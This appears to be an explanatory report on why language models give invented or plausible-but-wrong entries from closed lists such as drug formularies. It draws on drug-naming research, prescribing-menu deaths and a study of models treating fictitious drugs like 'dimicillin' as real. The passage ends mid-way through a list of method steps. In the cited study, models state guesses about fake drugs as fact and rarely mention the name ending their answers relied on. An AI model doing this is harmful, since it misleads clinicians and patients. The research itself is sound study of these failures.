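# How language models produce plausible but wrong answers inside closed vocabularies such as drug formularies

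## Closed vocabularies and the two kinds of wrong answer

A closed vocabulary is a fixed list of permitted answers, such as the drugs a hospital stocks or the codes a clinic uses to record diagnoses. Developers have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pick entries from these lists, for instance to turn a doctor's note into a drug order. Sometimes the model answers with an entry that does not exist. Researchers call this confabulation or hallucination, meaning a fluent, confident statement with no basis in fact. At other times the entry exists but is wrong for the patient. A reader may find the two errors equally convincing, but software that checks answers against the list can catch only the first.

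### Formularies

A formulary is the list of drugs that a hospital, insurer or health service allows or stocks. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Billstein Leber and colleagues, 2021), written for the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, describes it as "a continually updated list of available medications and related information" that reflects the judgement of clinicians who have reviewed the evidence. The American military kept basic drug lists as early as the Revolutionary War, and formularies spread more widely in the 1950s. In 1965 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, made them a requirement for reimbursement. In most hospitals today, a committee of physicians, pharmacists and other staff decides which drugs to add or remove.

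A formulary is usually far shorter than the list of all drugs on the market. According to Pharmacy Times, clinicians in a hospital with a closed formulary can usually choose from only one or two drugs in a given class and must request anything else. Ciccarello and colleagues therefore want each hospital to have a policy for using unlisted drugs. A language model restricted to the formulary will have no correct answer for some patients, because the right drug for them is not on the list.

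A prescriber ordering a drug must specify its name, strength (how much active ingredient each tablet or millilitre contains), form (tablet, capsule, solution) and route (by mouth, into a vein). Changing the strength, form or route gives a different product, and very often that product also exists.

### RxNorm and SNOMED CT

RxNorm, published by the National Library of Medicine, is the standard naming system for drugs available in the United States. The library's *RxNorm Overview* explains how it reconciles the different names that hospitals and drug databases use for the same product. The library groups strings such as "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET" into one concept, with the code 198013 and the normalized name "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet". The name gives the ingredient, strength and dose form, which here includes the route. The library also creates the more general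 entries "Naproxen", "Naproxen 250 MG" and "Naproxen Oral Tablet", and links them all. A model that answers "Naproxen" has therefore named a real RxNorm entry, but one without the strength and dose form a pharmacist needs to fill an order.

RxNorm's full data files include items that the library considers out of scope, and these items also have codes. Cotton balls are number 62959, so a program that accepts any code in the full files would accept cotton balls as a medicine. The subset of normalized names is the safer reference, and it covers about 60% of the drug names that the library receives.

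SNOMED CT is a much broader terminology. It covers diagnoses, procedures, organisms and body structures as well as drug products, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Overview*. Dublin Core's catalogue entry, *SNOMED Clinical Terms*, gives its size as over 350,000 concepts. Each concept has a unique number, one or more human-readable terms, and links to other concepts. In SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*, for example, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia each have an "is a" link to pneumonia, which has an "is a" link to infectious disease of lung. The two pneumonias are neighbours in the hierarchy and their codes are equally valid, but antibiotics work only against the bacterial one.

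Both lists change. The library publishes RxNorm monthly. It never reuses the code of a normalized name, but it occasionally remaps, splits or archives one. According to its release notes, SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) withdrew eleven concepts for patients awaiting a procedure and added chromosome bands in an edit of some 400 concepts. So a vocabulary is closed only within a particular version. A model that learned a code from older documents may produce it even though it is no longer valid.

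### How generic names are built

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the naming system for generic drugs. Its *Guidance on the use of international nonproprietary names (INNs) for pharmaceutical substances* (2017) counted some 9,300 names, with about 160 new ones a year. A name usually joins a "random, fantasy prefix" to a shared part that marks the drug's class. The WHO calls the shared part a "stem", but some writers use that word for the rest of the name, so this report uses "class affix" instead. Names ending in -cillin belong to penicillin antibiotics, those in -olol to beta blockers, and those in -azepam to relatives of diazepam. Some affixes come at the start of the name, such as cef- in the cephalosporin antibiotics. The WHO is still adding to its catalogue of affixes, and published the latest supplement to the 2024 edition, *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026), in February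 2026.

The system lets a clinician who knows montelukast, an asthma drug, guess what another drug ending in -lukast is for, but it also misleads. Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, examined a random sample of 71 single-word generic names. For 28, the WHO's book of affixes either omitted the name or listed it as lacking the preferred affix. Twenty of the remaining 43 had at least one other problem, such as an inconsistently spelled affix or one that resembled an unrelated affix. For example, the letters "vir" mark antivirals but also appear in virginiamycin, which is not an antiviral.

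The WHO wants related drugs to have related names, but it also wants names that nobody will confuse. Bryan and colleagues put this deeper conflict at the centre of their paper. The antibody drugs siplizumab and teplizumab differ only in their first two letters because the naming rules fix the last seven.

Many real drug names are spelled alike, so a language model that makes a small spelling error can produce the name of a different real drug. The naming rules also let anyone put a new prefix in front of -cillin and get a word that reads like a penicillin. For example, "belvocillin", made up for this report, follows the rules but is not the name of any drug.

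### How a language model writes a name

A language model produces text in tokens, which are often parts of words. At each step, it processes the question and the text it has already written, then computes a score for every token it can produce, typically tens of thousands or more. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

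The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor asks for an antibiotic and the model writes "amoxicillin" as three tokens, "am", "ox" and "icillin". If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99, the whole name has a probability of about 0.40. "Belvocillin", a drug that does not exist, might be written as "bel", "vo" and "cillin", with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0018, or roughly two answers in a thousand. The last probability is high because "cillin" is a natural ending once the model has written "belvo" in an answer about antibiotics, so a model that gets that far completes the false name 90% of the time.

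Models usually produce real drug names because of how they are trained. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the training text more probable, and "amoxicillin" occurs in a great deal of text. But no step in the procedure checks the finished name against a list of drugs. The formula that turns scores into probabilities (it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum) never yields exactly zero, so every string of tokens has some chance of being produced. Many systems discard the least probable tokens before picking one, but they do this based on probability alone, not on whether the drug exists.

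A developer can show the model the list. Owoyemi, Togunwa and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Source Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for Retrieving Accurate Medication Insights from Formularites*, built a chatbot on EMDEX, a Nigerian drug reference. Their software found the stored passages closest to a health worker's question and passed them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which wrote the reply. Including drug names in the prompt makes them more probable but does not rule out others, because the model still writes the reply token by token in the same way. Pharmacists who tried the chatbot rated their agreement that its output was accurate at an average of 3.76 on a five-point scale. This average does not show whether the poor answers named drugs that do not exist or gave wrong details about real ones, and these two faults need different remedies.

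### Counting the answers

Keeping them apart takes two definitions. An invalid answer is one that is not on the list, such as an invented drug or a code that does not exist. A valid but wrong answer is on the list but is not the right one for the case. Where it resembles the right one in spelling, sound, class or use, it is a near-miss substitution. If the model must always give exactly one answer, every answer falls under one of three headings:

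correct + invalid + valid but wrong = 100%

Whether an answer counts as invalid depends on the list. A real drug that the hospital does not stock is an invalid answer when the list is the hospital's formulary. The same answer is valid when the list is RxNorm, and may even be correct. Two evaluations of one model using different lists can therefore correctly report different rates of invalid answers.

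In a hypothetical case, a hospital asks a model for the drug entries for 100 patients, and a pharmacist who knows the right entries marks the answers. The hospital also runs a membership check, a program that looks up each answer in the formulary.

| Kind of answer | Example, where the right entry is "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet" | Number | Membership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet | 80 | passes |
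| Invalid | Naproxen 265 MG Oral Tablet, a strength that nobody sells | 12 | fails |
| Valid but wrong | Naproxen 500 MG Oral Tablet | 8 | passes |

The check finds only the 12 invalid answers. Of the 88 answers that pass, 8 are wrong, or about one in eleven, and a busy reader may trust them more because they passed a safety check. The number of failures is also a poor measure of the model's quality. Another model might give 80 correct answers, 2 invalid ones and 18 that are valid but wrong. It would be just as accurate as the first, but it would seem six times better to a hospital that looked only at the membership check.

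It would be tempting to rank the two kinds of error by danger, with the invented drug as the worse, since it is the more embarrassing. Harm does not follow from the kind of error, however. A pharmacy cannot dispense belvocillin, so an order for it may stop at the counter, at the cost of a phone call and a delay. It may also go further, if someone guesses which real drug the prescriber meant. A real name meets no such obstacle, and what happens next varies enormously. Bryan and colleagues collected cases in which people confused look-alike or sound-alike (LASA) drug names, every one of them a mix-up between two real drugs:

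- A family doctor prescribed mercaptopurine instead of mercaptamine to an infant with a kidney disease. After a month on the wrong drug the child had a shortage of all types of blood cell, and later recovered fully.
- A nurse gave an elderly man hydromorphone instead of morphine. The hospital discharged him, and he died of respiratory arrest on the way home.
- A premature baby received cisatracurium in place of vecuronium, another muscle relaxant. Staff noticed at once and saw no change in the baby's vital signs.

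All three are valid but wrong answers, so a membership check would have passed them. The outcome depended on the drug, the patient and how soon someone noticed.

Software can also enforce the list while the model is writing. Constrained decoding blocks every token that could not lead to a permitted entry, so an invalid answer never appears. In the hospital's case, a listed entry would replace each of the 12 invalid answers. If the other 88 stayed the same and all 12 became correct, the model would be right 92 times in 100. If all 12 became valid but wrong, it would still be right 80 times, and the valid but wrong answers would rise from 8 to 20. All 100 answers would pass the membership check in either case, so the check could not show how many of the 12 had become correct.

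## How people confuse similar drug names, on paper and in menus

A pharmacy shelf holds only real drugs, so a pharmacist who takes the wrong box has made a valid but wrong choice. *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* (Karet, 2023) reports that people were listing confusable drug names as early as the 1970s. The later research on look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) names is the longest record of errors made when every available answer is a real one. In much of it, researchers try to predict from spelling and sound which drugs people will confuse.

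### Measuring how alike two names are

The simplest measure of similarity between two names is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one into the other. Penicillin is an antibiotic, while penicillamine treats severe rheumatoid arthritis and Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The names are three edits apart, since inserting "a" and "m" after "penicill" and adding "e" at the end turns the first into the second.

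Bryan and colleagues measured the edit distance between their 71 sampled generic names and all 7,111 single-word names on the WHO's lists. Fifteen of the 71 were within two edits of another name. The closest names also tended to share a class affix. Of the pairs two edits apart, 84% shared one, compared with 26% of those four edits apart. So when a small misspelling produces another real name, that name will often look like a drug of the same class.

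Edit distance takes no account of length, although three changes matter more in a short name than in a long one. A letter-pair score does. It cuts each name into overlapping pairs of letters (pe, en, ni and so on) and counts how many pairs the names have in common:

score = 2 × shared pairs / (pairs in the first name + pairs in the second)

The Dice coefficient is 0 for names that share no pairs of adjacent letters and 1 for names with identical sets of pairs. Penicillin has 9 pairs, penicillamine has 12, and they share 8, so the score is 2 × 8 / (9 + 12) = 0.76. Hydralazine, for high blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, are also three edits apart but score only 0.60, because their differences fall in the middle and change more pairs.

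Unlike these two measures, a phonetic code accounts for sound, by giving the same symbol to letters that sound alike. Soundex, devised about a century ago for filing surnames, keeps the first letter, ignores vowels and turns the next three consonant sounds into digits. Penicillin and penicillamine both become P524, so the code can't distinguish them. But Soundex is crude. It depends so heavily on how a name begins that morphine (M615) and hydromorphone (H365) get codes with almost nothing in common.

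The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens proposed brand names with software called Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA). The software scores each pair of names from 0 to 100 for similarity in spelling and in sound, then averages the two scores. The FDA treats an average of 70 or more as high similarity, 55 to 69 as moderate and anything lower as low. The programme that chooses American generic names has used POCA since 2018 and usually rejects a proposed name that scores 80 or more against an existing one.

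Karet ran the software on 95 pairs of generic names that safety bodies had listed because people confused them. The average score was 69.5, and scores ranged from 90 for hydroxyprogesterone and medroxyprogesterone to 46 for metformin, a diabetes drug, and metronidazole, an antibiotic. About half the pairs scored below 70, so a screener who objected only to high-similarity names would have let them through. These included morphine and hydromorphone, the pair in the fatal mix-up that Bryan and colleagues describe, which scored 76 for spelling but only 36 for sound, for an average of 56. Olanzapine and quetiapine scored only 54, but people may confuse them because both are antipsychotics used for the same patients.

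POCA also found an average of 11 high-similarity matches among marketed drugs for each name Karet studied, and 33 for penicillin. For 72% of the names, it found a closer match than the drug they were listed with. Similar spelling clearly contributes to confusion, but it is a poor guide to which similar name someone will pick by mistake.

The lists used to judge the measures are part of the difficulty. Bruce Lambert, who studies drug-name confusion, told the FDA at a meeting on drug naming that a pair may be missing from a database of reported errors only because nobody reported the mix-up. Lambert (2003) therefore called one such list "an iron pyrite standard", meaning fool's gold. The lists also differ greatly in length. According to MDedge's *Drug name confusion*, the list kept by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, has about 528 pairs, each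 entered twice for cross-reference. A study of Thai hospitals cited in *Assessment of Orthographic Similarity of Drugs Names between Iran and Overseas* counted 5,327 pairs.

### Testing names on pharmacists

Researchers also measure name confusion by testing people directly. In 2025 Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues, in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, tested 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians on 77 drug names. They presented each name in conditions that made it hard to see, hear or remember. The participants typed the name they thought they had perceived, then picked it from a menu of alternatives. The researchers compared each name's error rate in the tests with the rate of real errors reported within a national US pharmacy chain.

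The two rates rose together, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The laboratory results therefore account for about a quarter (0.50 squared) of the variation in the logarithm of the real rates, which is respectable for a short test on 37 people. The test would help a regulator decide which of several proposed names carries more risk, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the comparison depends on which errors pharmacy staff reported.

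Earlier work had tested pairs of drug names, but regulators approve names one at a time, and people can confuse one name with several others. Hydroxyzine, for example, gets confused with hydralazine, hydrochlorothiazide, and the brands Hydrocet and Thorazine. Lambert and colleagues therefore added up all the errors for each name.

### How often it happens

A common estimate is that US pharmacies dispense the wrong drug about once in every thousand prescriptions, and that most of these errors involve similar names. At that rate, a pharmacy that fills 300 prescriptions a day would dispense a wrong drug about twice a week. Lizano-Díez, Figueiredo-Escribá and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors*, give a figure ten times as high, 1% of prescriptions dispensed. The study they cite covered dispensing accuracy in general, which may explain the difference.

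LASA errors are a much larger share of medication errors than of prescriptions. Bryan and colleagues cite an estimate that LASA errors make up about a quarter of all medication errors in the United States. This estimate is compatible with one wrong drug per thousand prescriptions, since most prescriptions involve no error.

Counts of reported errors have no denominator, so they don't give an error rate. US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, recorded 26,604 look-alike sound-alike (LASA) errors between 2003 and 2006, and Lizano-Díez and colleagues report that 1.4% of them harmed a patient. Nobody knows how many errors went unreported. Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety at University College London, estimates that staff report only about 1 in 100 prescribing errors and 1 in 1,000 errors in giving a drug. She gave these estimates in *Are electronic prescribing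 systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*, a May 2026 feature in The Pharmaceutical Journal. If she is right, a hospital may have few reports because its staff are too busy to file them.

Similar drug names may also affect nurses more than pharmacists. In *Differences in recognition of similar medication names between pharmacists and nurses*, the error rate among nurses was 9 in 43 for similar names and 6 in 68 for dissimilar ones. Pharmacists did no worse with similar names (43 in 466, against 68 in 576). The nurses made only 15 errors in total, and the difference was only marginally significant.

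### Capital letters and new names

Many hospitals and software suppliers print part of a confusable name in capitals, a practice known as tall man lettering. The FDA began recommending it for certain names in 2001. The rule ISMP (2023) prefers capitalises each name from the first letter that differs, but leaves any shared ending of two or more letters in lower case. The antipsychotic chlorpromazine and the diabetes drug chlorpropamide become chlorproMAZINE and chlorproPAMIDE. ISMP also lists penicillAMINE, and leaves penicillin in lower case.

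The evidence that the capitals prevent errors is mixed. ISMP cites a dozen publications, including laboratory studies and reviews, as evidence that tall man letters help people tell names apart or reduce errors, and four that found conflicting evidence or no benefit. One of the four, by researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, followed 42 American children's hospitals for nine years. It found no fall in LASA errors after hospitals widely adopted the lettering from 2007, and no sudden change around that year. The error rates were already low, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. A review that Karet cites found the lettering marginally effective and suggested a "quasi-placebo effect", because people benefited more when they knew what the capitals were for.

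Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter (2015) asked for a definitive study in *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?*, an editorial whose subtitle called the evidence "incomplete and conflicting". ISMP has since joined a four-year, FDA-funded project led by Lambert to test the lettering during drug selection, but it argues that hospitals should not wait for the result because the method is simple and the existing evidence is good enough. That is reasonable for a simple precaution, provided nobody drops a stronger check because the lettering is in place.

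Regulators can also change a drug's name. The antidepressant Brintellix went on sale in the United States in 2013, two years after the FDA approved Brilinta, which prevents blood clots. By June 2015 the FDA had received 50 reports of confusion between the two. Pharmacies had dispensed the wrong drug in 12 cases, though no patient took it. From June 2016 the antidepressant became Trintellix in the United States. Lizano-Díez and colleagues point out that it kept its old name in Europe, where the anti-clotting drug is called Brilique. They think it more likely that nobody reported confusion there than that none occurred.

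### When the computer offers the names

Electronic prescribing systems turn the formulary into a menu. The prescriber types a few letters and clicks on one of the entries that appear. If the system accepts only menu entries, nobody can order a drug that does not exist. The software limits the prescriber to a closed vocabulary, much as constrained decoding limits a language model.

The UK government says electronic prescribing could cut medication errors by 30%, but it also changes the kinds of error that occur. Franklin and her colleague Puaar studied a London teaching hospital as it moved from paper to an electronic system. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that wrong doses and illegible or incomplete orders became less common, while orders for the wrong drug or formulation, duplicated drugs and omitted drugs became more common. According to Franklin, when drugs were confused on paper,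 the doctor usually had the right one in mind and a nurse or pharmacist misread the handwriting. With a menu, the doctor is more likely to select the wrong drug. She thinks the drop in misreadings and the rise in wrong selections may have cancelled out, which would explain why national incident data show no clear rise in look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) errors.

Selecting the wrong drug from a menu can be fatal. Kaiser Health News' *At US hospitals, a drug mix-up is just a few keystrokes away* describes a Tennessee nurse who wanted Versed, a sedative, and typed two letters into a computerised medicine cabinet. She selected vecuronium from the results, which also begins with "ve" but paralyses the muscles. The patient received it and died.

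#### The death of Sidra Aliabase

Sidra Aliabase was born at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London in April 2024, almost 13 weeks early. On 8 May a doctor in the neonatal unit prescribed her sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride, at about five times the recommended dose for a baby of her size. She died on 10 May, aged three weeks. The doctor told the inquest that they had picked the wrong drug from a drop-down menu. The senior coroner recorded an accident contributed to by neglect (Wilcox, 2026, *Sidra Aliabase*).

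Excess phosphate binds calcium in the blood, so Sidra's calcium fell and her heart slowed. Long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder, made the effect worse. Blood gas results showed the low calcium from about 2 a.m. on 9 May, but clinicians did not recognise it until about 6.20 p.m.

A pharmacist had found the prescribing error before then. Sidra's records showed that her sodium was low, so the doctor had probably meant to prescribe sodium chloride. The pharmacist also noticed the overdose. It took about three hours to reach the doctor, and although the pharmacist warned about both the choice of drug and the dose, the doctor only reduced the phosphate dose and did not stop the drug. The pharmacist caught the wrong drug by comparing the prescription with Sidra's test results, because a search of the formulary would have found nothing wrong with sodium acid phosphate.

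Wilcox was still concerned that drop-down menus make errors more likely for drugs with similar names. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital (2026) replied in March that its software searches a catalogue of orders and shortens the list of matches as the clinician types. The hospital had asked the supplier, Oracle, whether it could reduce the risk, and had told staff to type more characters before choosing. It had also begun a monthly audit of prescriptions in the neonatal unit, which had found no further errors that caused harm.

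The hospital had already had a similar mix-up. Patient Safety Learning's *Babies died after hospital neglect* reports that two premature babies in the hospital's care died in 2020 after receiving sodium nitrite instead of sodium bicarbonate.

#### Penicillamine for penicillin

People also use menus to record allergies, and a wrong choice there can disable a safety check. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) concerned patients with a penicillin allergy whose records listed an allergy to penicillamine. Software that checks new prescriptions against such a record has no basis for flagging a penicillin.

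The alert describes two ways this happens. Some systems show drugs and drug groups in one alphabetical list, where penicillamine comes just above penicillin. Others search only the names of individual drugs. Penicillin is the name of a group, so when a clinician types "penicill", the software offers only penicillamine, the closest-looking entry. Once someone selects the wrong drug, record sharing can carry the mistake to other hospitals and clinics.

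NHS England searched incident reports from 2021 to 2023 and found 315 relevant cases. In one, a family doctor's records listed a nursing home resident's known penicillin allergy as penicillamine. The resident was prescribed penicillin, had a severe allergic reaction and died. Staff reported low or no harm in all the other cases, often because someone had noticed the error in time. The search counted only reported cases, so it does not show how many records are wrong.

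An NHS England alert gave health organisations until 20 November 2026 to find every patient with a recorded penicillamine allergy and have a clinician review the entry. Automatically changing every entry to penicillin would erase some correct records, because a minority of these patients really are allergic to penicillamine. Software that replaces an invalid answer with the nearest listed name runs a similar risk. The alert also asks organisations to work with their suppliers on safeguards, such as a warning when someone selects penicillamine.

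### How many letters to type

Software can enforce the hospital's advice to type more characters by showing no menu until the user has entered a minimum number. Julia Scott, a pharmacist and informatics officer at an English hospital trust, gave The Pharmaceutical Journal the example of gabapentin and pregabalin. A search for "gaba" anywhere in the name finds both drugs, while "gabap" finds only gabapentin.

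The rule works when two names differ near the beginning. The table uses the measures described above to compare five pairs of names that people have confused. The last column assumes a search that matches names from their first letter and counts a space as a character.

| Pair | Edits | Letter-pair score | POCA score | Characters needed to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prednisone, prednisolone | 2 | 0.90 | 85 | 9 |
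| Penicillin, penicillamine | 3 | 0.76 | not published by Karet | 9 |
| Morphine, hydromorphone | 6 | 0.53 | 56 | 1 |
| Metformin, metronidazole | 9 | 0.20 | 46 | 4 |
| Sodium chloride, sodium acid phosphate | 11 | 0.43 | not published by Karet | 8 |

A five-letter minimum would separate metformin from metronidazole, the least similar pair on Karet's list, but not the two drugs in the Aliabase case, whose names both begin with "sodium". The rest of their names are quite different, so a program that screened for similar spelling might well have missed them. In a menu, though, they appear together until the user starts typing the word after "sodium". A hospital that wants to know which drugs its staff may confuse therefore has to check what its own search box returns, as well as a list of similar names.

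Raising the minimum to nine characters would separate all five pairs, but it would slow down every order, and Scott warns that such rules have to be balanced against ease of use. Extra typing also can't bring up an entry that doesn't exist. In a system that searches only individual drugs from the first letter, a clinician who extends "penicill" to "penicilli" gets an empty list, which may at least make them stop. Scott also suggests breaking alphabetical order to separate penicillin and penicillamine in the menu, while Franklin favours making prescribers state what the drug is for.

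### How far the comparison with models goes

A language model restricted to a list has some of the same problems. Two names that begin the same way can both remain possible until late in the word, as they do in a search box. If the right name is missing from the list, as penicillin was in the allergy search, the model can only choose a wrong one. Familiarity may also affect both people and models. Bryan and colleagues cite research suggesting that how often doctors prescribe a drug affects the risk of confusion, and models tend to favour names that were common in their training text.

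People confuse drug names when they misread a label, mishear an order or click on the line above the one they wanted. A text-only model instead relies on associations learned in training, so it could easily confuse two drugs that often appear in the same sentences, even if their names have almost no letters in common. People may also confuse drugs by association, as when they mix up olanzapine and quetiapine, which are both antipsychotics. But a person who clicks on the wrong line may notice the mistake on looking again, whereas a model that has learned a false association may well repeat it when asked again.

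For this reason, the remedies may not work for language models. Separating two entries in a menu helps someone whose hand slips, but not a model that writes out the name without using a menu. Capital letters change the tokens that a model receives, but the research on tall man lettering tested human readers, so it doesn't show whether this change would help or hurt. Lambert and colleagues obtained their correlation of 0.50 from pharmacists and technicians, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with a model's own errors before using similarity scores to predict them.

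Speech is an exception. Clinicians have begun to use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, and NHS England urged them to do so in January 2026. Scott compares the technology to the spoken orders of the past, which were easy to mishear. She warns that a scribe could transcribe "penicillin" as "penicillamine", leaving the correctly spelled name of the wrong drug in the patient's notes.

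## How language models handle drug names, real and fictitious

A language model can correctly classify ampicillin as an antibiotic either because its training text included facts about ampicillin, or because it included so many other antibiotics ending in -cillin that the ending alone is enough. If a drug is rare or its name is misleading, a model that relies on the ending may instead describe another drug with the same ending.

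In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on the affixes that mark a drug's class, partly by asking them about fictitious drugs.

### Ampicillin, dimicillin and dimiglimto

The researchers took 653 drugs from the American Medical Association's list of class affixes, which gives an example drug for each affix. They invented two names for each drug. For ampicillin, they first replaced the beginning with nonsense of similar length and kept the affix "-cillin", which gave dimicillin. They then replaced the affix as well, which gave dimiglimto. They searched Google for each invented name to make sure that no medicine had it.

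Dimicillin, like belvocillin earlier, is a made-up penicillin name. No text describes it, so anything a model generates about it must come from its spelling or from the question. Dimiglimto shows how the model handles an unknown word with no affix.

The models were given two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the question was "What is dimicillin?" and the options were the definition that the affix implies, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open task, the question was whether dimicillin was effective and appropriate for a condition that the real drug treats. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each reply treated the drug as real. On 300 replies that people also labelled, its judgments matched the human labels 92.3% of the time.

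Mo and colleagues tested ten models. Three were lighter commercial models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Four were general models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one of which reasons before it answers. The other three, MedGemma 4B, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Meditron3-7B, had extra medical training. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

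The models did well on real drugs, and they accepted fake drugs more readily than nonsense words. In the multiple-choice task, the larger models chose the affix's definition more often than the 7B models did. That makes sense, since a model has to have learned what -cillin means before the ending can lead to a wrong answer. In the open task, even the medically trained models HuatuoGPT and Meditron3 often treated real, fake and nonsense names alike as valid medicines.

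The open question provides a hint by naming a condition, so the researchers also asked just "What is dimicillin?" Models still described it as a drug. Some even did so for "tablecillin", which adds the affix to an everyday word. When the researchers tried affixes with ten different nonsense beginnings, some affixes produced the class-based answer every time and others only sometimes or never. The most reliable included those for several narrowly defined groups of cancer drugs.

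Guessing that dimicillin is a penicillin is reasonable, and the WHO designed its affixes to allow such guesses. The error is presenting the guess as fact. When Gemini 3 Flash accepted a fake drug as real, it expressed uncertainty in only 1.8% of its replies, compared with 5.0% for real drugs. When OLMo and Meditron3 accepted fake drugs, they hedged in 27.1% and 33.6% of replies, respectively. Prompting models to reason first made them more cautious about fake drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

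### Scoring the affix's share

Fake drugs show that an affix can be enough to produce an answer. To find out how much it contributes when the drug is real, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name: ampicillin, dimicillin (only the affix is real), a word such as "ampiglimto" (only the first part is real) and dimiglimto. For each version they recorded p, the probability that the model gave to the correct definition or, in the open task, to the answer "Yes". Then:

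affix score = [p(dimicillin) − p(dimiglimto)] / [p(ampicillin) − p(dimiglimto)]

The numerator is how much the affix alone adds over pure nonsense, and the denominator is how much the full real name adds. In an invented example, p is 0.90 for ampicillin, 0.70 for dimicillin, 0.20 for ampiglimto and 0.10 for dimiglimto. The affix score is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75, so the affix alone accounts for three quarters of the name's effect. The same calculation for the first part of the name gives (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125. The remaining 0.125 is the whole-name score, the part of the effect that appears only when both halves are real. The researchers averaged each score over ten nonsense variants.

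Mo and colleagues called a drug affix-driven if its affix score was at least 0.1 higher than both of the others. If the real name did not reliably score more than 0.1 higher than nonsense, they recorded no signal. They calculated the scores for only three small models, because the calculation requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

| Model | Task | Affix-driven | Whole-name | No signal | Other |
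|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 384 | 34 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Open | 80 | 172 | 334 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 250 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 110 | 187 | 258 | 98 |
| Meditron3-7B | Multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 242 | 55 |
| Meditron3-7B | Open | 39 | 97 | 474 | 43 |

In the multiple-choice task, between 18% and 32% of the 653 drugs were affix-driven. Among drugs with a signal, the share was about half in each model. The share was lower in the open task, probably because an affix is enough to pick a class but gives little information about whether a particular drug suits a condition. Meditron3 had so many drugs with no signal in the open task because it accepted almost any word as a medicine, so real names had no advantage.

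These shares do not apply to everyday prescribing because the list has one drug per affix. An affix found in a single experimental compound counts as much as one found in a dozen common medicines.

A test of drug classes would not have revealed the shortcut, because Qwen chose the correct definition about as often for its affix-driven drugs (80.1%) as for its whole-name drugs (78.8%). A model that knows only the ending of a drug's name can still identify the drug's class.

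The shortcut seems more common with rare drugs. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each name appears in it. Thirty-seven of the 653 names never appeared, and 28 appeared at least a million times. In the multiple-choice task, more common names tended to have lower affix scores (a correlation of −0.21) and higher whole-name scores (0.17). Both correlations are weak, and in the open task the affix score had no clear relation to frequency.

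### When another drug's facts take over

Antazoline is an antihistamine found in some eye drops for allergies. When the researchers asked OLMo whether it was effective for allergic conjunctivitis, the model replied that antazoline narrows blood vessels, does not treat the underlying allergy and is not a standard treatment. The answer described naphazoline, a different drug with the same ending. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27. A score above 1 means the fake names with the drug's affix raised the probability of "Yes" more than the real name did.

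The affix may not be the only cause, since a model could also have learned to associate the two drugs from eye drops that contain both. But OLMo made a similar mistake with seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug with an affix score of 1.43. Asked about lung cancer, it cited breast cancer trials of other drugs ending in -ciclib. It correctly described minocycline, an antibiotic, and zolpidem, a sleeping pill, which both had high whole-name scores. Mo and colleagues chose these four cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

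The researchers also checked 70 replies, from several models, that had treated a fake drug as real. In 22 of them, every claim could be traced to a real drug. Another 33 mixed such claims with invented ones, so 55 of the 70 contained facts about real drugs. Often the model mistook the fake name for another name or a brand of a real drug and gave that drug's properties, which means that much of what looked invented was accurate information about a different drug.

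Asking a model to explain its answer is unlikely to reveal that it relied on the affix. Mo and colleagues had the three small models justify their choices on fake versions of 70 affix-driven drugs, where the affix was the only useful clue. Meditron3 chose the affix's definition 42 times but mentioned the affix in only 2 of those explanations. Qwen chose it 41 times and mentioned the affix in 8, and OLMo chose it 26 times and mentioned the affix in 12.

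### Where the affix acts inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the case of OLMo 3 7B. Each layer updates a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. To locate the part of this process that uses the affix, the researchers used a method called activation patching:

1. They ran the model on a question about a word like dimicillin and saved its activations.
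2. They ran it on the same question about a word like dimiglimto.
3. They repeated the second run, but replaced the activations for one token at one layer with those saved from the first run.
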